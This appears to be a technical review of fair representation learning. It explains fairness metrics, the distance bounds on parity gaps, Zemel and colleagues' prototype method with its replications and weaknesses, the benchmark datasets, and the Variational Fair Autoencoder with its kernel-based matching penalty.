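# Distribution matching for fair representation learning: removing sensitive attributes from latent codes, and what it costs in accuracy

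## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute from a latent code

Banks, insurers, hospitals and advertisers use models trained on past records to predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan or need a hospital bed next year. Those records often carry past discrimination, and a model that fits them closely will tend to repeat it. Engineers can change how the model learns or adjust its decisions afterwards. Fair representation learning, a branch of machine learning, instead changes the data before a model is trained on it. It replaces each person's record with a new set of numbers, computed so that the numbers for different groups, such as women and men, follow the same distribution. A model that receives only those numbers should then be unable to distinguish the groups.

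In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) trained a system to describe each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, with each prototype used equally often for both groups. This work gave the approach its present form, and researchers have since kept its aim while changing nearly every part of the system.

### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the gender or race column rarely stops a model from using gender or race, because the remaining columns predict the missing one. A model can use this duplicate information even if nobody knows it is there. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call it a redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In their example, deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had found that the preferences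 of a man's male friends predict his own.

An older example is redlining, the American practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour. A lender can do this using only addresses. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) lists a more recent case, in which Amazon introduced free same-day delivery but left mostly Black ZIP codes out of the service area in some cities. A rule that doesn't use race as an input could easily produce that boundary.

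Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting the column "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for the same reason. Deleting the column can also cause harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a community that steers its most talented students into engineering, while everyone else steers theirs into finance. Because it ignores group membership, an employer that selects for economics will pick the wrong people from that community.

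Information about the sensitive attribute (S from here on) is spread over many columns of the record, so removing it means transforming those columns together.

### Encoders, codes, owners and vendors

The encoder, usually a neural network, takes a person's features X and computes a latent code Z, typically a short list of numbers. A downstream classifier is any model later trained on Z to predict an outcome Y, and its prediction is Ŷ. The classifier's only input is Z (X → Z → Ŷ), so it cannot recover information that the encoder removed. The encoder's designer needs to know the sensitive attribute S for the people in the training data, because matching two groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

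Learning a fair code, rather than training a single fair classifier, is useful when one party holds the data and another uses it to classify people. Dwork and colleagues distinguish a trusted data owner from a vendor, who wants to classify people for its own ends. In their example, the owner is an online advertising network that sorts visitors into 66 market segments, and the vendor is Capital One, which uses the segment to choose which credit card to show. The owner does not trust the vendor and does not want to supervise it, but if the owner releases only descriptions that are already safe, the vendor can use them however it likes.

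Dwork and colleagues needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, which they acknowledged was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Zemel and colleagues kept the division of labour between data owner and vendor but learned the mapping from data instead. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguished two kinds of vendor the owner should worry about: an indifferent vendor, who wants accuracy and does not care about fairness, and an adversarial vendor, who wants to discriminate.

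*Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) adds a regulator. For example, a credit bureau might produce the codes, a bank might use them, and a government authority might check them. A trusted bank with access to the original data can always balance accuracy and fairness at least as well as it could with the codes, and often better. The paper calls this difference the "cost of mistrust". It arises because the restrictions that stop a hostile vendor also limit honest ones. I think the whole method should be judged by this cost, and the case for a code is weak if the only user of the data is willing to be fair.

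### Measuring accuracy, fairness and leakage

Suppose there are N people, with true labels y (1 for the positive outcome, 0 otherwise) and predictions ŷ. Zemel and colleagues define accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |y_n - \hat{y}_n|$$

With yes-or-no predictions this is the share of people the classifier gets right.

The demographic parity gap compares how often the two groups receive a positive prediction, whatever their true labels:

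$$\Delta_{DP} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)|$$

The equalized odds gap compares mistakes instead. It adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=0)| + |P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid S=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid S=1, Y=1)|$$

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that applies only to people with the favourable true label. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced both criteria, take Y = 1 as the favourable label, so equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. For example, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. Madras and colleagues use Y = 0 as the favourable label, which matters when comparing published numbers.

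These measures can disagree sharply. For example, a bank might receive loan applications from two groups of 100 people, with 60 who would repay in the first group and 40 in the second. If it approves exactly those 100 people, it has perfect accuracy and an equalized odds gap of zero, but a parity gap of 0.2. If it instead approves 50 in each group, choosing as well as it can, the parity gap falls to zero. But it then refuses 10 people in the first group who would repay and lends to 10 in the second who would not, so accuracy falls to 0.9 and the equalized odds gap rises to a third. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ.

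Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity. They add that a lender can satisfy parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but only if the labels are reliable. McNamara and colleagues point out that conditioning on Y may be unsuitable when discrimination has already affected the labels. Re-arrest records, for instance, partly reflect where the police patrol.

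Group rates say nothing about whether similar people get similar treatment. For that, Zemel and colleagues use consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the k people whose original features are nearest:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big|\hat{y}_n - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in kNN(x_n)} \hat{y}_j\Big|$$

The consistency formula printed in the paper sums the neighbours' predictions without averaging them. This must be a mistake, because perfect agreement would then not score 1. A classifier that rejects everybody has a perfect consistency of 1, so consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

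The last measure, attribute recovery, is the accuracy of a new classifier trained to guess S from the code Z after the encoder is fixed. Zemel and colleagues take 0.5 as the floor, corresponding to random guessing. That floor is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 70% of the people are men, always guessing "man" scores 0.7 without using the code. Averaging the accuracy over the two groups fixes this, because any constant guess then scores 0.5.

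### Equal outcomes and hidden membership

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, while preventing attribute recovery means ensuring that nobody can work out S from the code. Hiding S completely guarantees equal positive rates, but equal rates from one classifier do not show that S is hidden.

Write P₀ and P₁ for the distributions of codes in the two groups. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set E of codes, which for a code with finitely many values is half the sum of the absolute differences:

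$$d_{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_E |P_0(E) - P_1(E)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P_0(z) - P_1(z)|$$

Now take any yes-or-no classifier g on Z. All it does is divide the codes into a set it accepts, call it A, and the rest. Its positive rates in the two groups are P₀(A) and P₁(A), and A is one of the sets over which the maximum runs. Therefore

$$\Delta_{DP}(g) = |P_0(A) - P_1(A)| \le d_{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

A vendor cannot get around this bound by randomizing its decisions. If g accepts each code z with some probability between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when that probability is 1 for codes more common in one group than in the other and 0 for the rest, which makes g a yes-or-no classifier again. The bound also holds whatever the vendor is trying to predict, which makes releasing codes attractive.

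Suppose the code has three values, with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.2. A vendor who accepts only people with the third value accepts 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 0.2, which is the largest the bound allows. A vendor who accepts only people with the second value accepts 30% of each group, so there is no gap. Of the eight possible yes-or-no classifiers on this code, four have a gap of 0.2 and four have none. An owner who tests one classifier and finds no gap therefore can't conclude that the next vendor's classifier will have none.

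The same distance also determines how well S can be guessed from the code. McNamara and colleagues show that the largest parity gap any vendor can achieve equals 1 minus twice the lowest possible balanced error in guessing S (the error rate averaged over the two groups). A vendor achieves this gap by guessing S as well as possible and accepting the people it places in one group. In the example, the best guess assigns the third value to the second group and the other two values to the first. This is right for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the balanced error is 0.4 and the largest parity gap is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

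In practice, P₀ and P₁ are known only through samples. If an owner trains a classifier to recover S and it fails, a better one might still succeed, so measured recovery gives only a lower bound on the true distance. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, which used a simple linear predictor. The true distance also limits only classifiers that use Z alone. A vendor who already has a customer's postcode can use it to recover information about S that the encoder removed.

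Matching the groups' codes does not control the equalized odds gap either. In the loan example, treat the bank's second set of decisions as a two-valued code. Half of each group has each value, so the distance between the groups' codes is zero, but the equalized odds gap is a third. To limit that gap, the owner has to match the groups separately among people with Y = 0 and among people with Y = 1. Madras and colleagues show that the gap is at most the sum of the distances between the groups' codes in these two cases.

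Dwork and colleagues point out that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. If an advertiser's categories satisfy parity between people with HIV and everyone else, the advertiser may still be able to target people with AIDS, who are a subset of those with HIV. Similarly, an encoder that removes S as it was defined can leave finer distinctions in the latent code.

### The common training objective

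Total variation distance is hard to estimate and awkward to minimise directly, so most methods replace it with something a computer can reduce step by step. Their objectives nearly all have the form

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, D(Z_0, Z_1) + \beta\, L_{\text{rec}}$$

Here f is the encoder and g is a classifier that the owner trains alongside it. The prediction loss measures how badly g predicts Y from the code, and the matching penalty D measures how far apart the two groups' codes are. Methods differ mainly in D, which may compare average prototype assignments, use a kernel-based distance between samples, or depend on how well an adversary guesses S. The weight λ sets how much predictive accuracy the owner will give up for a closer match. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. At a very large λ, the encoder can satisfy the penalty by giving everybody the same code, which carries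 no information about S or Y.

The reconstruction loss, which some methods omit by setting β to zero, measures how well a second network, the decoder, can rebuild X from the code. It is included for vendors whose task the owner does not know. McNamara and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They show that if the probability of the outcome changes smoothly with a person's features, an encoder that trades reconstruction error against leakage of S also minimises an upper limit on the corresponding trade-off for the unknown task. But the reconstruction loss conflicts with the penalty, because a faithful copy of X includes its redundant encodings of S. Madras and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving S to the decoder separately, so the code does not need to contain it.

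### The datasets behind the numbers

Most published results come from a few tabular datasets of personal records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, counted 118 uses of Adult and 35 of German Credit. Both datasets have faults that affect how much a reported gap or accuracy means.

The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey in the United States. It has 48,842 rows and 14 features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The sensitive attribute S is usually gender. Zemel and colleagues used 45,222 of the rows; about 7% of the full set have missing values.

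German Credit describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with 20 attributes each and a label for whether they paid on time. Zemel and colleagues used age as S. Sex would have been a poor choice, because nobody can recover it from the standard release. One value of the personal-status column covers both women who are married, divorced or separated and men who are single, although the original documentation assigned every value to one sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns that results relying on the extracted variable are "noisy at best". *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the column into male and female and uses the result as its sensitive attribute.

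Heritage Health comes from a prize competition on predicting hospital stays from insurance claims. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) lists features such as counts of lab tests, prescriptions and claims. The name covers several different tasks, however:

| Source | People | Label | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | 147,473 | any days in hospital that year | age over 65 |
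| *Predict Responsibly* | 66,813 | Charlson Index above 0 | age over 70 |
| *SoFaiR* | about 95,000 | Charlson Index above 0 | gender combined with age |

The Charlson Index scores a patient's other illnesses as a guide to survival. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and *SoFaiR* (2022) both base their label on it, but the 2013 experiments use a different label, so comparing "Health" accuracies across papers is often a mistake.

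Adult's faults are the best documented because *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the dataset from census files with the exact incomes restored. The $50,000 threshold turned out to be extreme. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Since nearly 90% of people in those groups fall below it, a model can be accurate on them by predicting a low income almost every time. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

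Changing the income threshold also changes the findings about fairness methods. Ding and colleagues found that reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a threshold near $25,000, close to the median, than with one near $50,000. A method's small loss of accuracy on Adult may therefore be due to the threshold.

Ding and colleagues' replacement for Adult, ACSIncome, draws on the much larger American Community Survey. The 2018 version has 10 features and covers 1,664,500 people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. It keeps the $50,000 income threshold so that it can stand in for Adult, though by 2018 about 37% of the people in it were above that threshold. Ding and colleagues also supply versions with other thresholds. Always predicting the more common label gives 63.1% accuracy, while boosted decision trees, a strong standard method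 for tabular data, reach 79.7%.

More data did not eliminate the disparities. The difference in true positive rates between White and Black people, the equal opportunity measure, was 11.5 points on the rebuilt Adult data and 14.8 on ACSIncome. The survey covers every state, and results also depended heavily on which state the data came from. The 2013 prototype method cut the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Some later work has adopted both remedies. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which studies how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the rebuilt Adult and ACSIncome, sets the income threshold at the median by default, and then varies it.

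## Matching average prototype assignments: Zemel et al.'s Learned Fair Representations

Zemel and colleagues called their 2013 prototype method Learned Fair Representations, or LFR. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, describe it as "fair clustering", because each prototype acts as the centre of a cluster, and knowing a person's cluster should give you no information about S. The LFR paper won ICML's Test-of-Time Award in 2023, and the committee praised its influence on fairness research. Later tests of how well the method works gave mixed results.

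### From a record to a list of assignments

A prototype is an invented person, a point $v_k$ with a value for every feature in the record. The data owner chooses how many prototypes there are (K), and training decides where they lie. To encode a real person $x_n$, LFR measures the distance d from that person to each prototype and turns the distances into probabilities with a softmax:

$$M_{nk} = P(Z=k \mid x_n) = \frac{e^{-d(x_n, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d(x_n, v_j)}}$$

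Nearer prototypes get larger probabilities, and the K probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there are two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from a person, that person's assignment probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, and each group has its own weights:

$$d(x_n, v_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i^{(s)} (x_{ni} - v_{ki})^2$$

Here D is the number of features and s is the person's group. Separate weights let the same feature count for more in one group than in the other. Zemel and colleagues added this to handle cases like Dwork and colleagues' example of engineering and finance students. On Adult, the feature whose weights differed most between the sexes was "never married", which counted for more among women. With separate weights, however, the encoder needs S for every new person, not just for the people in the training data.

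### Three losses and their weights

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

The first is the matching penalty. Write $\bar M_k^{(1)}$ and $\bar M_k^{(0)}$ for the average assignment to prototype k among people with S = 1 and S = 0. The penalty adds up the differences:

$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \bar M_k^{(1)} - \bar M_k^{(0)} \right|$$

It is 0 when both groups use every prototype equally and 2 when they use entirely different ones.

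For the reconstruction loss $L_x$, LFR rebuilds each person as a blend of the prototypes, $\hat x_n = \sum_k M_{nk} v_k$, and adds up the squared errors. The prediction loss $L_y$ works similarly. Each prototype has a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1, which acts as its own predicted probability of a positive outcome, and a person's prediction is the blend

$$\hat y_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk} w_k$$

$L_y$ is the usual log loss, which punishes confident wrong predictions most.

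Zemel and colleagues fitted the prototypes, prediction weights and feature weights together with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. With ten prototypes and the 1,157 features of the Health data, the model has about 13,900 parameters, which is small for a machine learning model. They fixed the loss weight $A_x$ at 0.01 and tried 30 combinations of the other two, using 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for both $A_y$ and $A_z$, plus 0 for $A_z$.

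Those weights make sense only if $L_x$ and $L_y$ are averages over people, but the printed formulas use sums, while $L_z$ can never exceed 2. For 30,000 people with an average log loss of 0.4, $L_y$ would be 12,000. Even with the smallest prediction weight and the largest parity weight, prediction would contribute 1,200 to the total and parity at most 20, so parity would have almost no effect on training. The experiments presumably used averages. Ren and MacKay (2019), in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*, a University of Toronto course lecture, divide both sums by the number of people.

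AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, includes a worked example on Adult that shows how the loss terms conflict. It uses ten prototypes, with weights of 2 for parity, 0.1 for reconstruction and 1 for prediction. Over 4,250 steps, the prediction loss fell from 0.82 to 0.45 and the reconstruction loss from 2.53 to 1.69. The parity term started at 0.010, doubled to 0.020 about halfway through, then fell to 0.009. This is probably because the initial prototypes carried little information about anyone, and as they became useful for predicting income, they also began to separate men from women until the parity penalty reduced that separation.

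### Why equal assignments give equal average predictions

The penalty never looks at predictions, but it controls their averages because each prediction is linear in the assignments. Ren and MacKay write out the argument. Average the predictions over the $N_1$ people with S = 1 and swap the order of the sums:

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n:\,s_n=1} \hat y_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left( \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n:\,s_n=1} M_{nk} \right) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \bar M_k^{(1)}$$

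The same steps give $\sum_k w_k \bar M_k^{(0)}$ for the other group. If the two groups' average assignments are equal, their average predictions are also equal for any prediction weights $w_k$.

A small penalty also guarantees a small difference. Half of $L_z$ is the total variation distance between the groups' average assignments, and the weights $w_k$ act like acceptance probabilities, so the earlier bound on the parity gap applies:

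$$\left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left(\bar M_k^{(1)} - \bar M_k^{(0)}\right) \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_z$$

These statements are about average scores. The derivation does not cover the cut-off a bank would use to turn a score into a decision to approve or refuse a loan. The accuracy and discrimination formulas in the 2013 paper use $\hat y_n$, which the model defines as a probability, and the paper describes no cut-off. If the published gaps are differences between average probabilities, they measure the same quantity that the penalty was designed to reduce.

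### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods on German Credit, Adult and Health. The baseline was logistic regression with no fairness adjustment. Regularized logistic regression, from Kamishima and colleagues, adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the predictions and S. Fair naive Bayes, from Kamiran and Calders, ranks people with an ordinary naive Bayes classifier, then changes the training labels of the highest-ranked rejected members of the protected group to "accepted" until both groups have the same share of positive labels. It then trains a second classifier on the altered data.

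The experiments used two rules to choose each method's settings, both applied to validation data. One picked the model with the smallest discrimination, ignoring accuracy. The other picked the model with the largest accuracy minus discrimination, which gives the two equal weight.

The paper reports its results mostly as bar charts, which show how the methods rank more clearly than their exact scores. Under both rules and on all three datasets, LFR reached very low discrimination while keeping fairly high accuracy. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health data. Regularized logistic regression was steadier but did not match LFR overall. Among the models chosen for low discrimination, LFR also had the highest consistency on each dataset. Zemel and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, but a model whose predictions barely vary from person to person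 also scores high on consistency.

Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, and found that more prototypes gave better accuracy but worse fairness.

Zemel et al. tested for leftover information about S in two ways. First, they trained a linear predictor to guess S from the prototype assignments. Its accuracy was much closer to 0.5 than that of a similar predictor using the original features. Second, they compared the groups' average use of each prototype on test data. The largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027 on Adult, and the other datasets gave similar results. They concluded that S had been "essentially forgotten".

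The last experiment tested whether a vendor could use the codes for a task the owner had not planned for. Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult records and trained LFR as before, with gender as S and income as the label. They then trained a linear predictor of age on each person's K assignments. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor that used the original features, and its parity gap was more than 97% smaller.

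### What matching averages leaves out

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos et al., 2015) points out that the penalty compares only average assignments, so the groups can have equal averages and still have very different assignments. For example, one group's assignments might always be 0 or 1 while the other's lie in between.

Here is the smallest version of the problem, with two prototypes and prediction weights $w = (1, 0)$:

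| Group | Share of the group | Assignments | Score | Accepted at a cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | everyone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | no |
| Second | half | (1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| Second | half | (0, 1) | 0 | no |

Both groups have average assignments of (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is zero. Both also have an average score of 0.5, as the derivation implies. But nobody in the first group passes the cut-off, while half of the second group does. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 reverses the advantage, because everyone in the first group then passes and still only half of the second.

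The assignments also reveal everyone's group, since only members of the first group have two equal numbers. A hostile vendor could accept everyone in that group and no one else, which would produce a parity gap of 1, the largest possible.

Softmax assignments never reach exactly 0 or 1, but LFR can come very close to this pattern. If the feature weights for one group shrink towards zero, so do its distances, and each member's assignments approach an equal split across the prototypes. Large feature weights for the other group give nearly all-or-nothing assignments. The prediction loss discourages the extreme case, because everyone in the first group would then get the same score. The penalty does not discourage a milder version, in which one group's assignments are sharper than the other's.

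The linear test for S could not have detected this. Suppose the groups are the same size and the penalty is zero. By the same derivation, a linear guess at S has the same average, a, in both groups. Its average error is then at least 1 − a among people with S = 1 and at least a among people with S = 0, so the error over everyone is at least one half. The test therefore can't score above 0.5, even in the example above, where the product of a person's two assignments identifies their group perfectly. When the groups differ in size, the best possible score is the one from always guessing the larger group.

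The age experiment has the same weakness. Its vendor also used a linear predictor, so a small gap between the groups' average predictions follows largely from the algebra. The parity gap fell by more than 97%, but this does not show what would happen with a decision tree or a neural network. The accuracy result is more informative, because the derivation does not guarantee that the assignments will be useful for predicting age.

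### Releasing one prototype or the whole vector

The problem disappears if the owner gives the vendor only the number of a single prototype, drawn at random with the probabilities $M_{n1}, \dots, M_{nK}$. This is strictly how the 2013 model defines Z. Each group's shares at the prototypes are then the averages that the penalty compares, so the total variation distance between the groups' codes is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} L_z$. This distance limits the parity gap of every classifier trained on the codes, linear or not.

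The Adult result gives a rough limit on the parity gap. If no prototype's share differs between groups by more than 0.0027, the gap is at most 10 × 0.0027 / 2, or about 0.014, with ten prototypes and about 0.04 with 30. These limits apply to the test sample, and sampling error would widen them for the whole population.

In the worked example, each member of the first group would get prototype 1 or 2 by coin toss. Half of the second group would always get prototype 1, and the other half would always get prototype 2. The vendor would find the same 50–50 split in both groups, so it could not tell the groups apart.

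The owner also has to draw each person's prototype only once and keep the result. If a vendor could request two independent draws per person, members of the second group would always get the same prototype twice, while half of the first group would get two different ones. A vendor that accepted only people with two different prototypes would then produce a parity gap of 0.5.

Drawing a prototype at random can give two people with identical records different codes, and so different decisions, which individual fairness is meant to prevent. A single prototype also carries less information than K probabilities, so accuracy will usually fall. The age experiment used the full vector of probabilities, so its accuracy figure does not apply to the safer option of releasing a single prototype.

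### Independent runs of LFR

Several groups have since run the method, including Louizos and colleagues, who built their own version with 50 prototypes. On Adult, it had the highest accuracy and lowest discrimination of the methods they compared, although a random forest could still recover S from its codes. On German Credit, it discriminated more than their own models. On Health, where only 15% of patients went to hospital, every method appeared to predict "no hospital stay" for everyone. A model that does this has no parity gap and is about 85% accurate, so good results on Health may be weak evidence that a fairness method works.

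Edwards and Storkey used LFR as a baseline on Adult and on about 100,000 hospital records. They tried 100 random settings on each of five data splits, and varied the weight of the parity gap relative to accuracy from 0 to 3 instead of fixing it at 1. Their adversarial method did better than LFR in most cases.

The closest thing to a direct replication is in Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*. They modified an implementation that Zubin Jelveh had published in 2015, and checked that it matched the original accuracy and discrimination on Adult and German Credit. They then ran it on ten new splits of each dataset. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of predicting the more common label for everyone, calculated from the label shares that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine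 Learning Classifiers*, and Louizos and colleagues report:

| Dataset | LFR's parity gap | LFR's accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.015 | 0.594 | 0.70 |
| Adult | 0.012 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Health | 0.002 | 0.690 | about 0.85 |

The gaps are tiny, as they were in 2013, but giving everyone the same answer would have scored higher on all three datasets and left no gap.

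The accuracy formula may be part of the reason. Ravishankar and colleagues used the one from 2013, which gives only partial credit for a predicted probability. Giving everyone on Adult a score of 0.25, roughly the true share of high earners, would produce an accuracy of just 0.63. If they applied the formula to probabilities, LFR's decisions after a cut-off could be more accurate than the figures in the table. Even so, those figures are weak evidence that LFR preserves useful information. Ravishankar and colleagues' own method had a similar gap on Adult (0.005) and an accuracy of 0.767. They also found that LFR changed individual scores erratically, with large increases and large decreases within both groups.

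Ravishankar and colleagues raise a further problem with any method that makes decisions independent of S. The outcomes that follow those decisions can still be unequal. For example, a housing voucher helps a family find a home, but landlords may treat families differently. The researchers simulated this by treating each dataset's label as a decision and generating a later outcome from it. In one version, the bias in the later step exactly cancelled the bias in the decision, so the final outcomes were already equal. When LFR equalised the decisions on Adult, it created a gap of 0.11 in the outcomes.

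The broadest test is by Chen and colleagues, who ran 17 fairness methods, counting variants, on eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They used seven kinds of classifier and repeated every run 50 times. By their measures, LFR significantly improved fairness in 71% of cases, more than any other method. It was also the worst at preserving predictive performance, with large, significant losses in 89% of cases.

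LFR's average rank was 2 on the parity gap but 15 on the difference between the groups' overall error rates. You would expect this pattern from a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, because it has almost no parity gap but its error rates differ between the groups whenever their base rates do.

Chen and colleagues say LFR loses performance because it doesn't take performance into account. This can't be the whole explanation, because prediction error is one of its three losses. The settings may matter more. The current version in AIF360, which also derives from Jelveh's code, defaults to five prototypes and a parity weight 50 times the prediction weight. Its documentation lists no group-specific feature weights among the fitted values, so this version seems simpler than the 2013 model. The toolkit's worked example also produces new labels as well as new features, and a classifier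 trained on both would learn to reproduce LFR's predictions instead of the real outcomes.

Chen and colleagues judged whether each method's gain in fairness justified its loss in performance by comparing it with a deliberately crude alternative, which replaces a random share of an ordinary model's predictions with the more common label. They then counted how often each method offered the best balance of fairness and performance. LFR did so in 34% of cases on the small German Credit dataset and in none on Adult.

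## Matching whole distributions with a kernel: the Variational Fair Autoencoder

LFR describes each person by their assignments to a few prototypes, and its penalty compares only the two groups' averages. Louizos and colleagues tried to remove both limits with the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE). Its codes are lists of 30 or 50 unrestricted numbers, and its penalty compares the groups' whole distributions of codes.

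### How a variational autoencoder makes a code

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short code, the decoder rebuilds the record from the code, and training adjusts both networks to make the copy accurate. A variational autoencoder adds randomness, and processes each person in four steps:

1. The encoder takes the person's features and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code.
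2. The program draws a code at random from the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
3. The decoder turns the code into a probability for each possible value of the original features.
4. Training raises the probability of the person's true features. It also pulls the person's normal distributions towards a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1, called the prior.

The VFAE gives S to both networks as an extra input and uses the same prior for both groups. For one person, training maximises

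$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,s)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, s)\big] - KL\big(q(z \mid x,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution of codes for that person, and p(x | z, s) is the probability the decoder gives the true record. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior p(z). Since the decoder receives S directly, repeating S in the code does not help it reconstruct the record, while any extra information in the code increases the KL term. Training therefore favors codes that carry less information about S.

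### Keeping the label, and letting S back in

Louizos and colleagues warn that if S and Y are correlated, removing S from a code trained only to rebuild the record can leave the code random with respect to Y, and so useless for predicting it. They therefore added a second latent layer. The label Y and a noise variable Z₂ together produce the code Z₁, and then Z₁ and S produce the record. A vendor would receive Z₁, while Z₂ captures the variation in Z₁ that the label does not explain.

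A logistic regression trained alongside the other networks predicts Y from Z₁. When a person's label is missing, the model uses this prediction instead, so it can learn from partly labelled data. Louizos and colleagues trained both layers together because a first layer trained alone might discard information about the label before the second could preserve it.

The shared prior does not guarantee that the two groups' codes match. It only penalizes departures from the prior, and a reduction in prediction loss can outweigh that penalty. If Z₁ predicts Y well, people with Y = 1 will tend to have codes in the same region, and the group with the higher base rate will have more people there. The code then carries information about S because S is correlated with Y. In the earlier loan example, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, so if a code separated repayers from defaulters, the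 total variation distance between the groups' code distributions would be at least 0.2.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To reduce this leak, Louizos and colleagues added a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two codes are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(z, z') = e^{-\gamma \|z - z'\|^2}$$

It equals 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For N₀ codes z from one group and N₁ codes z′ from the other, the squared MMD is

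$$\frac{1}{N_0^2}\sum_{n,m} k(z_n, z_m) + \frac{1}{N_1^2}\sum_{n,m} k(z'_n, z'_m) - \frac{2}{N_0 N_1}\sum_{n,m} k(z_n, z'_m)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar across groups as within them, so in large samples the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, they cancel only if the distributions are identical.

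For example, suppose the code is a single number and γ = 1. Everyone in the first group has the code 0, while half of the second group have −1 and half have +1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so comparing averages would find no difference. The squared MMD does find one:

- Within the first group, all codes are identical, so the average similarity is 1.
- Within the second group, half of the pairs are identical and half are 2 apart, with similarity e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The average is 0.509.
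- Between the groups, every pair is 1 apart, so the average similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.368.

The result is 1 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.368, or about 0.77.

This number depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.01, any two of these codes have a similarity of almost 1, and the squared MMD falls to 0.0003 even though the groups have no codes in common. With a very large γ, any two different codes have a similarity of almost 0, so in a sample without duplicates the formula gives about 1/N₀ + 1/N₁ whatever the distributions are. An encoder can therefore reduce the penalty while keeping differences between the groups at a scale where they barely affect the kernel.

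Computing the penalty exactly requires a similarity for every pair of people in a training batch. Louizos and colleagues approximated it with D random features of each code:

$$\psi(z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\gamma}}\; zW + b\right)$$

W is a matrix of random normal numbers, and b contains random offsets between 0 and 2π. The program averages each feature within each group, squares the differences between the groups' averages and adds the squares. The amount of arithmetic then grows in proportion to the batch size instead of its square. But "The Variational Fair Autoencoder" used 500 features and batches of 100 people, so this method took more arithmetic than comparing all the pairs would have.

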